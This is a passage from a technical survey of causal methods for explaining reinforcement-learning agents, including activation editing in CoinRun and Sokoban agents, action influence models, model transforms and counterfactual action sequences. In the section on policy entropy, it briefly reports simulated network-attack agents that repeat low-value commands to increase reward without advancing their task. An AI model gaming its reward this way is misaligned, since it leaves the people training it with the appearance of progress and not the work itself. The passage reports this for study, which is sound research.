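contribution of activation i = aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂V/∂aᵢ (s·a) ds

The contributions add up to the difference between the actual value and the value with every activation set to zero. Hilton and colleagues collected these contributions from a few thousand game images, compressed them into a handful of directions, and labelled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One direction seemed to respond to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

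The labels were still only hypotheses. To test one, they multiplied the next layer's weights by the matrix P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖². This matrix removes the part of a vector that lies along the direction v and keeps the rest, so the layer no longer received anything along v. They then ran each network on 10,000 levels and recorded what the character had hit when it failed.

| Percentage of levels failed because of | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
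|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw direction made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left other kinds of failure about as common as before. The game and the definition of failure stayed the same, so the change in the policy caused the extra failures. The other kinds of failure serve as a control, because general damage to the network would have made them more common too.

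The enemy edit was less selective. Hilton and colleagues report no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities, but failures due to enemies moving right rose from 12 levels to 97, far more than chance would explain. They point out that enemies can change direction, so an agent that ignored an enemy moving left might hit it after it turned. This explanation is plausible, but the failure totals aren't enough to confirm it.

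The bottom row of the table shows the effect of changing the environment instead of the network, for comparison with the edit. Making the buzzsaws invisible added about 32 percentage points of buzzsaw failures, while removing the direction added about 12, or 39% as many. Further editing raised this to only about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have another way of detecting buzzsaws. More generally, if a network has a backup, deleting a feature may have little effect even though the network normally uses it.

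The edits created new failures, but explaining the failures an agent already has is harder. In one case, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the blade came back into view too late for the character to avoid it. The character might have avoided the blade if the policy had memory or if the game never hid the blade. Unlucky draws from the action probabilities also contributed to many of the failures. The edits also don't show whether the agent seeks the coin or just runs right, which other researchers investigated by moving the coin.

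Finding a readable direction also seems to require training on varied levels. Hilton and colleagues trained further networks on fixed sets of levels and had two researchers judge whether the networks' features were interpretable. On average, they rated 20% of features interpretable after training on 100 levels and 84% after training on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements were subjective and noisy. The networks trained on 100 levels also completed only 62% to 64% of unseen levels, so this method was hardest to apply to the agents whose failures most needed explaining.

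### Reading a plan from a Sokoban agent

Unlike a buzzsaw, which is visible on the screen, a plan concerns moves the agent has not made yet. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

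The agent is model-free, meaning it was given no model of how the game responds to actions. Its architecture, DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), has three layers with memory and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Agents of this type solve more levels when forced to stand still for a few steps at the start. This looks like planning, although learned rules of thumb might have the same effect.

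Bush and colleagues trained probes for two concepts. One is whether the agent will step onto a given square later in the episode, and from which direction. The other is whether a box will be pushed off the square, and which way. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never), so a probe that reads the 32 numbers for one square needs only 5 × 32 = 160 weights.

They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. The probes did far better than ones that received the visible board instead of the agent's memory, so most of their success was due to computation the network had already done. When drawn on the board, the probes' predictions tend to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they become more accurate while the agent stands still.

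### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these paths, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes and targets. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth along either route. Without intervention, the agent chooses the short route. The researchers made 25 designs of each kind, which became 200 levels with rotations and reflections.

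At every step, the researchers added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, or to the box's starting square, until the agent had made that move. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an edit that only disrupted the agent's behavior did not count.

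The table gives success rates in percent, with standard deviations over five probes or five random controls. The random vectors were about as long as the probes' vectors.

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, probe | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, probe | Box-Shortcut, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
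| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The probes' vectors did better in all six comparisons, but in five of them the random vectors still sent the agent the long way in about 30% of levels. The large standard deviations show that some random vectors worked much better than others. Random vectors may have done this well because each level has only two routes, so any edit that disrupts the short one leaves the long one. The strongest evidence that the content of the edit matters is therefore the Box-Shortcut result in layer 3, where random edits hardly ever worked.

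When Bush and colleagues left out the "never" vectors, success rates dropped in both kinds of level, but much more in the Agent-Shortcut levels. They suggest that the agent plans its own movement largely by picking squares to avoid, and relies less on avoidance when it plans where to push boxes. So the near-perfect Agent-Shortcut scores came more from marking the short route as one to avoid than from marking the long route as one to take.

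### When an edit is too strong

They then varied the strength α and added direction vectors to zero to three squares of the long route. Moderate edits worked better than weaker or stronger ones. Adding vectors to more squares helped when the edits were weak and hurt when they were strong.

Bush and colleagues explain this by the range of activations that the network normally produces. Editing extra squares makes up for an edit that is too weak to change the plan, but when a strong edit has already pushed the activations outside the range seen in ordinary play, extra squares push them further. The later layers learned to process only ordinary activations, so training didn't determine how they would respond to others.

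If the behaviour changes while the level stays fixed, the edit altered something that matters to the policy. But if the edited activations could never occur in an actual game, the result may be weak evidence of how the agent normally makes its choices. Atrey and colleagues raised a similar objection to saliency maps, which they said rely on altered images inconsistent with how the game generates its pictures. The rise and fall in the Sokoban agent's success shows that strong edits break something, but it doesn't show that moderate edits resemble normal play.

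Some editing methods stay closer to normal activations. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares the usual straight-line edit with one that follows the curved surface on which a network's natural activations lie. Another option is to copy activations from a real run. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) does this with a language model trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game, overwriting the activations for one board with those for another. As a control, the experimenters used a random, unrelated board as the donor, and its move carried over in only 12 of 100 cases. They conclude that the effect depends on the donor board's content rather than general disruption. Copied activations are natural on their own but may still clash with what the rest of the network has computed about the original board.

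### Which variable did the edit change?

A probe's vector may mix the variable that drives an action with others that only accompany it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in another Sokoban agent with the same architecture (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*). They inspected all 96 channels of its memory, 32 in each of three layers, and identified 59 as "path channels". For example, if a path channel for "right" is active on a square, the agent will later walk right or push a box right from that square.

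They then edited either these channels or the directions found by probes, and measured how often this made the agent switch to an action they had chosen.

| Success rate of the edit (%) | Channels | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3 ± 2.1 | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent movement | 53.2 ± 2.1 | 20.7 ± 0.7 |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "Probes find a predictive, not causal representation". A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. The evidence for this conclusion is much stronger for agent movement than for box movement, where the two scores are close. The 53.2% may be too low, because the agent-movement channels affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves where it was pushing one.

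They also tested the channels by erasing the previous value each one had stored and letting the network recompute the channel from the current observation. They did not set the activations to zero because that could itself take the network off-distribution. Erasing the previous values of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To check whether the difference was just due to the number of channels, they repeated the test on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

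The architecture seems to lead to this solution reliably. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels, with similar connections between them, in four more networks trained from different random seeds. This partly addresses the concern from the grid mazes that another training run might have produced a different agent.

Changing an agent's memory can also correct an explanation based on behaviour alone. The agent that Taufeeque and colleagues studied usually takes the shorter route, but it seems to favour whichever plan is closer to completion, which in ordinary levels is usually the shorter one. In one specially built level, they loaded the agent's memory with two partial plans, one for a path of length 13 and one for a path of length 7. When both plans were two squares short of completion, the agent took the longer path. When the longer plan had three squares left and the shorter had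 two, it took the shorter path.

Sometimes an edit derived from recorded runs doesn't work at all. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a small network without memory to reach a goal by either of two routes. It took the upper route with probability 0.43. They averaged the network's activations in runs along each route, subtracted one average from the other and added the difference to the activations. This standard method is called contrastive activation addition. The probability of the upper route was 0.41 after this edit and 0.45 after a random edit.

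Both runs reach the fork with the same observation, so a network without memory has the same activations h in both, and the difference is h − h = 0. The averages differ only because the runs pass through different squares afterwards. The vector therefore encodes the agent's route rather than its cause. In DeepMind's equations, the runs parted because of the random seed ω, which determined the action drawn at the fork, so there was no earlier internal difference to find. The Sokoban agent has a memory, which can hold a plan that a probe could detect before the first move.

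Poupart and colleagues built a better vector by asking how a small change in the activations would alter the probability of each action taken, and weighting the answers by how well the run scored:

v = average of (G − b) × ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here G is the return under a new reward for taking the desired route, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. This vector raised the probability of the upper route to 0.82. But they built it to change the choice, so its success doesn't show that the network normally stores a route preference in that direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines whether a successful edit recreates an activation that the model naturally uses, since edits that change behaviour in the same way can correspond to different internal representations.

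An agent can also have an internal variable that probes can detect but that only weakly affects its actions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes to find language models' internal estimates of hidden facts in a game, such as an opponent's secret card. Adding the probes' vectors changed the models' choices consistently, but only a little. If such a model plays badly, correcting its estimate may not help much, because the estimate has little effect on its choices.

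### Repairing a failure from inside

Steering a capable agent onto a worse route shows what it relies on, but trying to repair an existing failure is more useful for explaining that failure. Bush and colleagues did this with 200 levels in which one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent solved none of them. It pushed the first box onto the nearby target, which blocked the corridor.

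The agent solved the vast majority of these levels if it was made to stand still for a few steps first. In a similar set of levels, it needed longer waits for longer corridors. It solved at least half the levels with corridors of length 2 without waiting, but needed to wait three steps to do the same with corridors of length 14. Its plan seems to extend backward from the far end of the corridor, and the agent makes its first move before the plan has reached the entrance.

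Bush and colleagues then edited the agent's internal variables instead of letting it wait. When they added a vector for stepping into the corridor, or one for pushing the first box out of the way, the agent solved levels that it otherwise failed. Neither the level nor the definition of success had changed, so this is good evidence that the failure lies in the policy. This evidence is more specific than the maze results because it points to a missing piece of the plan.

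The success of an edit depended heavily on the layer. In layer 2, the vector for stepping into the corridor worked very well, while the vector for pushing the box did no better than a random edit. In layer 3, the box vector was much more successful than the corridor vector. An analyst who tried only one layer could have wrongly concluded that one of these variables had no influence.

Taufeeque and colleagues repaired a different failure by editing weights. Their agent had trained on 10 × 10 boards, counting the outer walls. It solved a zigzag level on boards up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, because the activations representing its plan faded as the path got longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve similar levels up to 25 × 25. Stronger scaling was less reliable. On one 40 × 40 level, a factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop while other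 activations changed chaotically from step to step.

The original output stage works only on boards of the training size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small probe that predicts the same next action 77.9% of the time. The repaired policy therefore differed somewhat from the one they had trained. But they used the same probe before and after scaling the weights, so the improvement still comes from the scaling.

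As with the delivery robot, the attribution depends on the comparison. We attribute the failure to the original policy if we compare it with the scaled network on the same board, but to the size of the board if we compare the original network's performance on this board and a smaller one.

### When the policy narrows before performance falls

Editing a network takes a lot of work, and it is tempting to diagnose a policy by watching it during training instead. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, do this with agents that learn to attack simulated computer networks. One of the signals they track is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices:

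H = −Σ over a of π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, and zero when the policy always chooses the same one. Goel and colleagues report that entropy shrinks and one action starts to dominate well before a problem shows up in overall performance. They say their framework exposes the "causal mechanisms" that govern how a policy forms.

An early warning is useful whether or not it is a cause. But the fact that one change came before another is weaker evidence of a cause than the result of an edit. Suppose the delivery robot, which took the bridge with probability 0.8, learns always to take it. Its entropy falls from 0.50 to zero, and its success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Later, floods leave the bridge open only 10% of the time, and the success rate drops to 0.10. The fall in entropy came before this drop but did not cause it, since restoring the old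 policy would lower the success rate further, to 0.08.

If a simulator's dynamics and reward stay fixed throughout training, only the policy changes, so any lasting fall in average reward must come through the policy, whatever happens to its entropy. A loss of entropy may not have caused the fall, because both could result from something else in the training process, such as learning too often from out-of-date experiences. Performance curves also usually average over many episodes, so they may show a problem late even if it began at the same time as the entropy collapse.

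Low entropy can also be a sensible response to a bad reward. Goel and colleagues mention attackers that repeat low-value connection commands, which increase their reward without advancing the attack. A policy that settles on these commands is doing what the reward encourages. The entropy curve would look much the same if the learning algorithm had got stuck, but that would call for a change in training, whereas a bad reward calls for a new reward.

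An intervention could separate these possibilities. For example, an analyst could copy the agent from before the collapse and continue training it twice in the same simulator, once as usual and once with its entropy kept from falling. If performance fell equally in both runs, the loss of entropy was not responsible. Goel and colleagues make one similar comparison. They report that replaying some stored experiences more often than others, a common way to speed up learning, can make learning worse in large networks. This is stronger evidence for an effect of the replay method than the timing of the collapse is for an effect of entropy.

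Bush and colleagues also examined the Sokoban agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of its training. It began to benefit from standing still at about the stage when probes could read its plans well. On its own, this timing would be open to the same objection, since many abilities improve together early in training. But the researchers also put a different plan into the finished agent's memory, and the agent took the other route.

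## StarCraft, Taxi and highway driving: explaining an agent through its environment

Most people who use an agent cannot edit its activations, and a vector that makes a Sokoban agent take a longer route would mean little to them. Many researchers therefore explain agents through the environment. They describe what an action achieves, or what would have to be different for the agent to behave as someone expected. These explanations are easier to follow, but it is harder to tell what we can learn about the policy from them.

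### Why not build barracks?

In the strategy game StarCraft II, players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained a model-free agent on a reduced version of the game with nine state variables and four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train units and attack. They wanted to answer questions like "Why did the agent do this?" and "Why didn't it do that?"

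Their answers come from an action influence model, which is a structural causal model with an action attached to every arrow. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For example, the number of units depends on the numbers of supply depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains units:

Units = F_train(Depots, Barracks)

The researchers draw the arrows by hand. During training, a regression fits the equations to the agent's recorded experience, and each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

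To explain why the agent built a supply depot, a program follows the arrows forward from that action. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. For a "why not" question, the program compares two such chains. Suppose the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and someone asks why it built a depot instead of barracks. The program uses the equations to work out the state in which barracks would supposedly have been the better choice, which differs from the actual state only in having 3 depots instead of 1. The answer is therefore that the agent built a depot because it needed more depots to reach its goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

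To test whether such answers help, Madumal and colleagues split 120 people into four equal groups. Everyone watched clips of the agent playing, and three groups could ask for explanations. All participants then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know".

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Action influence model | 10.90 |
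| Action influence model, more detailed version | 10.20 |
| Which variables an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The simpler causal explanations led to significantly higher scores than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than the list of variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version had no significant advantage over either. None of the explanations significantly increased trust in the agent. The scores are modest, since answering "I don't know" every time would have given a score of 8.

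Predicting the agent's next action is a sensible test, because the policy determines that action. But people may have predicted better simply because they had learned how StarCraft works and assumed that the agent played sensibly. Madumal and colleagues make a similar assumption when they use the equations to predict actions automatically. Their program picks the action whose equation gives the largest difference between the predicted and current values, because they expect the agent to try to follow the optimal policy. With linear regression, the program was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft but only 56.9% of the time in BipedalWalker, a walking task with continuous actions.

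The assumption may do little harm when an agent plays well. If its policy is optimal, the dynamics and the reward largely determine what it does, so a good account of them also predicts the policy. But a failing agent may be failing because its policy isn't optimal, and then the explanation can credit it with a good reason it didn't have.

### An explanation that would fit any policy

The grass-sand maze shows how this can happen. When agent A went left in the original mazes, an explanation based on a model of the maze would be that going left leads to the pill. That explanation is true and would be the same for agent B, but A's choice depended on the floor, not the pill.

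In their follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Madumal and colleagues write that action influence models capture causal relationships "that exist in agent's knowledge about the world". But a model-free agent need not have such knowledge. The researchers supplied the causal arrows themselves and fitted the equations in a separate model alongside the policy. To test the answer about barracks, one could give the trained agent 3 depots, change nothing else, and see whether it then builds barracks.

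The same difficulty affects a more recent method. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, survey the field and add experiments of their own. In one, they train a network f to predict the next state from the current state and action, s′ = f(s, a), and score the importance of each feature of the state by how strongly it affects the prediction:

Iᵢ = average of |∂f(s, a)/∂sᵢ|

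They present this as a way to find which features matter for the agent's decisions. In CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, they find that the pole's angle matters most.

The policy π does not appear in this formula. At most, it affects which states go into the average. For an agent with a continuous action a = π(s), the full effect of a small change in feature i on the next state has two parts:

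ds′/dsᵢ = ∂f/∂sᵢ + (∂f/∂a) × (∂π/∂sᵢ)

The first part is the feature's effect with the action held fixed, which depends only on the physics. The second is the feature's effect through the agent's choice of action, which the importance score leaves out. An agent that always pushed the cart left would have ∂π/∂sᵢ = 0 for every feature. In the same states and with the same actions, it would still get the same importance scores as an agent that chose its actions based on the pole. CartPole's actions are discrete, so a change in the action probabilities replaces the derivative of π, but the conclusion is the same.

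Another experiment in the survey shows what such scores could miss. An ordinary agent learned CartPole with eight extra features that hinted at the best action during training. When da Costa Cunha and colleagues replaced the hints with noise, its average return fell from 416 to 15. A second agent, which never saw the extra features, scored 500 both times, so the task was still solvable and the first agent's policy was at fault. The first agent failed because it relied on the hints, but the hints do not affect how the cart and pole move. An accurate model of that motion would therefore give them no importance and would point to physical features such as the pole's angle. This follows from the formula for the survey's dynamics-based scores, although the survey does not compute them for this agent. A separate feature analysis in the survey shows that the agent relied on both the physical features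 and the hints.

Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' evidence for their scores does not address this problem. The predictions of f correlate almost perfectly with the true next states (r = 0.997 on average over two tasks), so f models the physics well. The scores also vary 82% less between similar states than random scores do. But a method that always gave each feature the same score would not vary at all and could still be wrong about every agent. The survey also claims that causal explanations "faithfully reflect agent reasoning" because they come from the decision-making model itself. Here they come from f, while a separate network makes the decisions.

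A model of the dynamics is still useful, because an engineer can use it to predict what an action would do when choosing a better one. Explaining why the agent chose as it did also requires changing what the agent observes and seeing whether its choice changes.

### Retraining a taxi in a different world

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains what an agent does by changing its environment. In one example, a taxi has to pick up a passenger in a small grid with walls. An observer expects the taxi to drive straight to the passenger, but it goes somewhere else first. A program lets the taxi drive through walls and retrains it, but the taxi still makes the detour. The program then removes the rule that the taxi needs fuel to move and retrains it again. Now the taxi drives straight to the passenger, which suggests that the observer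 did not know it needed fuel.

The general problem has four ingredients: an environment M, the agent's learning algorithm, a set of permitted changes called transforms, and the anticipated policy π̃, which covers only the states where the observer has an expectation. Let M′ be the environment after a sequence of transforms, and π′ the policy that the algorithm learns there. The explainer looks for the sequence with the smallest distance d(M, M′) such that

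π′(φ(s)) = ψ(π̃(s)) for every state s that π̃ covers

φ maps states of the original environment to states of the changed one, and ψ does the same for actions. If a transform ignores the fuel level, for example, φ maps all states that differ only in fuel to the same state. In the experiments, the distance is the number of single changes.

Finkelstein and colleagues used five kinds of transform. These ignore part of the state, drop a precondition of an action (such as having fuel), keep only an action's most likely outcome, let the agent choose among an action's possible outcomes, or ignore any effects of an action that switch something off. The change must be small because a large enough one could make almost any behaviour sensible. The transforms must also mean something to the observer, or the result will not explain anything.

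The explainer tries the transforms in order of total distance, using a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. This guarantees the smallest explanation if distances add up and no transform reduces the distance from the original. Retraining takes most of the computation. Ten transforms whose order doesn't matter give 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations of up to three, the depth limit in the experiments. The agents trained for at least 600,000 episodes in each environment, so trying every combination from scratch would take more than 100 million episodes.

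The explainer can reduce this by starting from the policy it already has instead of training a new one, and by testing transforms in groups. If removing all the walls makes no difference, it does not try removing them one by one. Testing in groups may miss an explanation, since two changes can each matter and still cancel out, as they did when the clinic raised its time limit and retrained its robot.

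In 12 environments, the full search matched the anticipated policies best, but in one of them it took more than seven times as long as the search with both shortcuts. In the single-agent environments, the faster search matched at least 84% of the anticipated choices on average.

The observers were programs that planned optimally with an incomplete model of the environment, such as one without the fuel rule or the walls, and no people took part. The results therefore show that the search can find a gap of this kind when a suitable transform is available, but not how often real observers are surprised for such reasons or whether people would understand the explanations.

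### The same network or a new one

Finkelstein and colleagues train again after changing the environment, whereas the analyst in the maze experiments reran the same network. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same agent.

Suppose the delivery robot earns −1 for every minute, and has learned to always take the road, which takes 12 minutes. An observer who knows that an open bridge takes only 8 asks why it avoids the bridge. If the bridge is blocked with probability p, a trip over it takes on average

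8(1 − p) + 20p = 8 + 12p minutes

This is less than 12 when p is below one third, but p is actually one half, so the road is better. A robot retrained in a town where the bridge is blocked less than a third of the time would take the bridge, so the blockages explain why avoiding it was worth learning. But the already trained robot cannot see the bridge from the depot and would take the road at any value of p. Running the same network in the new town would therefore show no effect of the blockages on its choice.

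Analysts can retrain an agent to learn which features of the task make a behaviour worthwhile, or run the existing network to learn what it responds to now. In the taxi example, removing the fuel rule without changing the fuel gauge leaves the first observation the same, so the original network would still set off for the fuel station, assuming it always picks the same action for the same observation. To find out whether the network uses the gauge, the analyst should change the reading without retraining.

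*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2022) uses a separate causal model for each of the two questions. One model describes how state features affect the action that a given policy selects. The other describes how rewards, transitions and values affect which actions are selected.

Retraining can also hide the defect that an analyst is looking for. If agent A were retrained on mazes with every combination of floor and pill, it would presumably stop following the floor and behave like agent B. This would fix the problem and show that the original mazes encouraged the habit, but an analyst who saw only the retrained agent would not learn that the habit had existed.

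A retrained agent may also behave differently just because training is partly random. If the taxi's detour happened by chance in one training run, it could disappear after retraining in any environment, and the explainer would wrongly attribute the detour to whichever rule it had just removed. Retraining several copies in the unchanged environment would help rule this out. If they all visit the fuel station and the copies trained without the fuel rule do not, the rule is a much more convincing explanation.

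In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) ask a question like the taxi observer's but keep the trained policy. Their system takes the action a user wanted and generates a picture of what the world should have looked like for the agent to choose it. It does this with a reverse world model, a network trained on the agent's experience played backwards to predict an earlier state from a later state and the action that led to it.

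Singh and colleagues tested the method on 70 people, using an agent that makes coffee from odd ingredients in a simple game world. In each of four videos, the agent failed because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both. The control group saw the video and four snapshots, and the other group also saw what the agent "expected" at each snapshot. The researchers report that seeing these expectations significantly improved people's understanding of the policy.

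The researchers deliberately overfitted the agent and never showed it moved, blocked or missing objects in training, so its failures depended on both the altered room and a rigid policy. Explaining the failures through the room is practical because a user can fix the room but not the policy. However, the reverse world model learns which states came before an action in past experience, and the finished policy may not take the same action in those states. One could check this by arranging the room as in the picture and running the agent.

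### Would other actions have avoided the crash?

Knowing that a different situation would have prevented a failure doesn't help if the agent could not have brought that situation about. For example, a car might have avoided a collision by being in the left lane, but it could not have changed lanes if another car was already there. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) therefore searches for actions that the agent could have taken from a point shortly before the failure.

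The user supplies a failure function F(s), which is 1 in states that count as failures and 0 elsewhere. In the highway simulator, a failure is a collision. A passenger who cares about fuel might also count wasteful driving, and the method would work the same way. ACTER goes back k steps from the failure and replaces the agent's actions A with a new sequence A*. It also needs the stochastic configuration, which is the values of all random factors outside the agent's control in that episode, such as the weather or the behaviour of other cars. Gajcin and Dusparic assume access to the simulator, so they can replay these values.

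A new sequence is valid if it avoids the failure under the original configuration:

F(state reached by A* under the original configuration) = 0

This is a hindsight question, like those about the delivery robot's failed trips. Among valid sequences, ACTER favors those that stay close to the original actions, change few of them, change recent ones, and still avoid the failure in simulations of other configurations. The paper calls this last criterion "stochastic uncertainty", although a high value means the sequence works reliably. On the highway, the actions are discrete, so closeness is the share of actions changed, and the first two criteria measure the same thing.

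Usually no single sequence is best in every respect, so ACTER uses an evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, which keeps a population of sequences and produces new ones by combining and mutating them. It retains the sequences that no other beats in every respect. The user gets several options, perhaps one in which the car brakes and another in which it changes lanes.

| | Highway | Farm |
|---|---|---|
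| Failure | Collision | The tomato plant dies |
| Failures studied | 247 in 1,000 episodes | 62 in 2,000 episodes |
| Steps replaced (k) | 5 | 10 |
| Failures with a valid alternative found | 89% | 100% |
| Best comparison method | 53% | 92% |
| Reliability over other configurations | 0.85 | 0.0 |

The comparison methods pick one important step, such as one where the agent was unsure, and try random replacements for that action only. ACTER can change every action in the window, so it predictably found more alternatives. The successful highway sequences changed only about 1.5 of the 5 actions on average, which is a more informative result.

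The remaining 11% of crashes may have been avoidable. The car has five possible actions, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences of five steps. With a population of 50 and 5 generations, ACTER tries about 300 of them at most. Trying all 3,125 for each of the roughly 27 unresolved crashes would take fewer than 90,000 short simulations and would show whether any five actions could have prevented them. An exhaustive search is impractical on the farm, where there are about 26 billion sequences of ten steps even if water is given only in whole litres.

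The farm's reliability of 0.0 is puzzling. Gajcin and Dusparic explain that the plant often died because the agent had not harvested it in time, and that harvesting sooner would have saved it. This should work in more than one kind of weather. Read literally, their formula requires a sequence to succeed under every possible configuration, which might explain the zero. But they describe the measure as the share of simulated configurations in which the plant survives.

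### Avoidable by action, or only by luck

A valid sequence shows that the agent could have avoided the failure on that occasion, given what the weather or the other drivers did, but the agent did not know in advance what they would do. To judge its choice, we also need to know how often the original choice and the alternative each work in general. The delivery robot's failures, with the bridge blocked half the time as before, show how what would have worked on one occasion can differ from what works in general.

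| Failed trip | Alternative | Would it have worked that day? | How often the alternative works | How often the original choice works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked bridge, 15-minute limit | Road | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| Road while the bridge was open, 10-minute limit | Bridge | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| Road while the bridge was blocked, 10-minute limit | Bridge | No | 50% | 0% |
| Blocked bridge, 10-minute limit | Road | No | 0% | 50% |

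With a 15-minute limit, the robot that got stuck at the bridge could have avoided failure by taking the road, which was also the better choice before it set out. With a 10-minute limit, the same robot had made the best choice and would have succeeded only if the bridge had been open. The robot that took the road while the bridge was blocked made a bad choice, but taking the bridge that day would not have changed the outcome.

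An alternative that would have worked in hindsight can still be bad advice. Suppose a ferry gets the robot to the clinic in 9 minutes on one day in ten, and happened to do so on a day when the bridge was blocked. The ferry would pass ACTER's validity test. But a robot that switched to it would arrive on time on 10% of days instead of 50%.

ACTER prefers reliable sequences in order to exclude such cases, and its highway alternatives avoided a crash in 85% of the simulated configurations, which is encouraging. But the results do not include the same figure for the agent's original actions. If those would also have avoided a crash 85% of the time, the crashes were largely bad luck and the alternatives are generally no better. If they would nearly always have led to a crash, there is much more reason to change the policy. Running the original actions through the same simulations would show which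 is true.

The hindsight part of this requires the simulator. Two earlier papers, *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) and *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces* (2023), use a structural causal model to look for better action sequences, and the later one states that it assumes no hidden confounders. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) has since proved that recorded episodes alone, in any number, cannot determine what another action would have done under the same disturbance.

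The paper's example uses a random number U between 0 and 1. One action gives the outcome U, and the other gives U in one possible world and 1 − U in a second. Each action produces the same spread of outcomes in both worlds, so no amount of ordinary data can distinguish the two worlds. But if one action gave 0.9, the other would have given 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces over a short time, such as a boat's engine and a current, there is a good approximation. The analyst takes the observed outcome and adds the difference that a trained model predicts between the two actions:

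estimated outcome = observed outcome + μ(s, a′) − μ(s, a)

Here μ(s, a) is the model's prediction for action a in state s, and a′ is the alternative action. The observed outcome already includes the current's effect, so the method does not require knowing how strong the current was. On four simulators, the method raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcomes from 38–46% to 86–96%. It can fail at discontinuities such as sudden contacts, including collisions, so crash records without a replayable simulator are likely to be a hard case. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) uses counterfactual returns during training to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck in its environment.

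Gajcin and Dusparic also tested whether ACTER's sequences help people. They showed 60 participants ten crashes with explanations. Half saw which action to change and what to do instead, and the others saw only which action to change. Everyone then had to diagnose and correct nine new crashes without help.

| | Full alternative sequence | Only the action to change |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
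| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Each group had 30 people, so the first row corresponds to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270. The full sequences made no significant difference to performance on either task, but the people who saw them rated the explanations as more useful and were significantly more confident that they understood the agent.

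## Pendulum and robot table tennis: disturbing actions and summarising the effects

ACTER explains one crash at a time, so finding out how an agent generally fails would mean comparing hundreds of alternative sequences. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for a single summary of an agent's behaviour across all its episodes. They disturb the agent's actions slightly, record how the total reward changes, and fit a small causal model with one cause and one effect. In this method, called nonlinear targeted causal reduction, the target is the quantity Y that the analyst wants to explain, here the cumulative reward over all or part of an episode.

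### Nudging an action instead of replacing it

At each step t, the agent picks an action Aₜ, and the environment receives that action plus a small random number:

action carried out = Aₜ + δₜ

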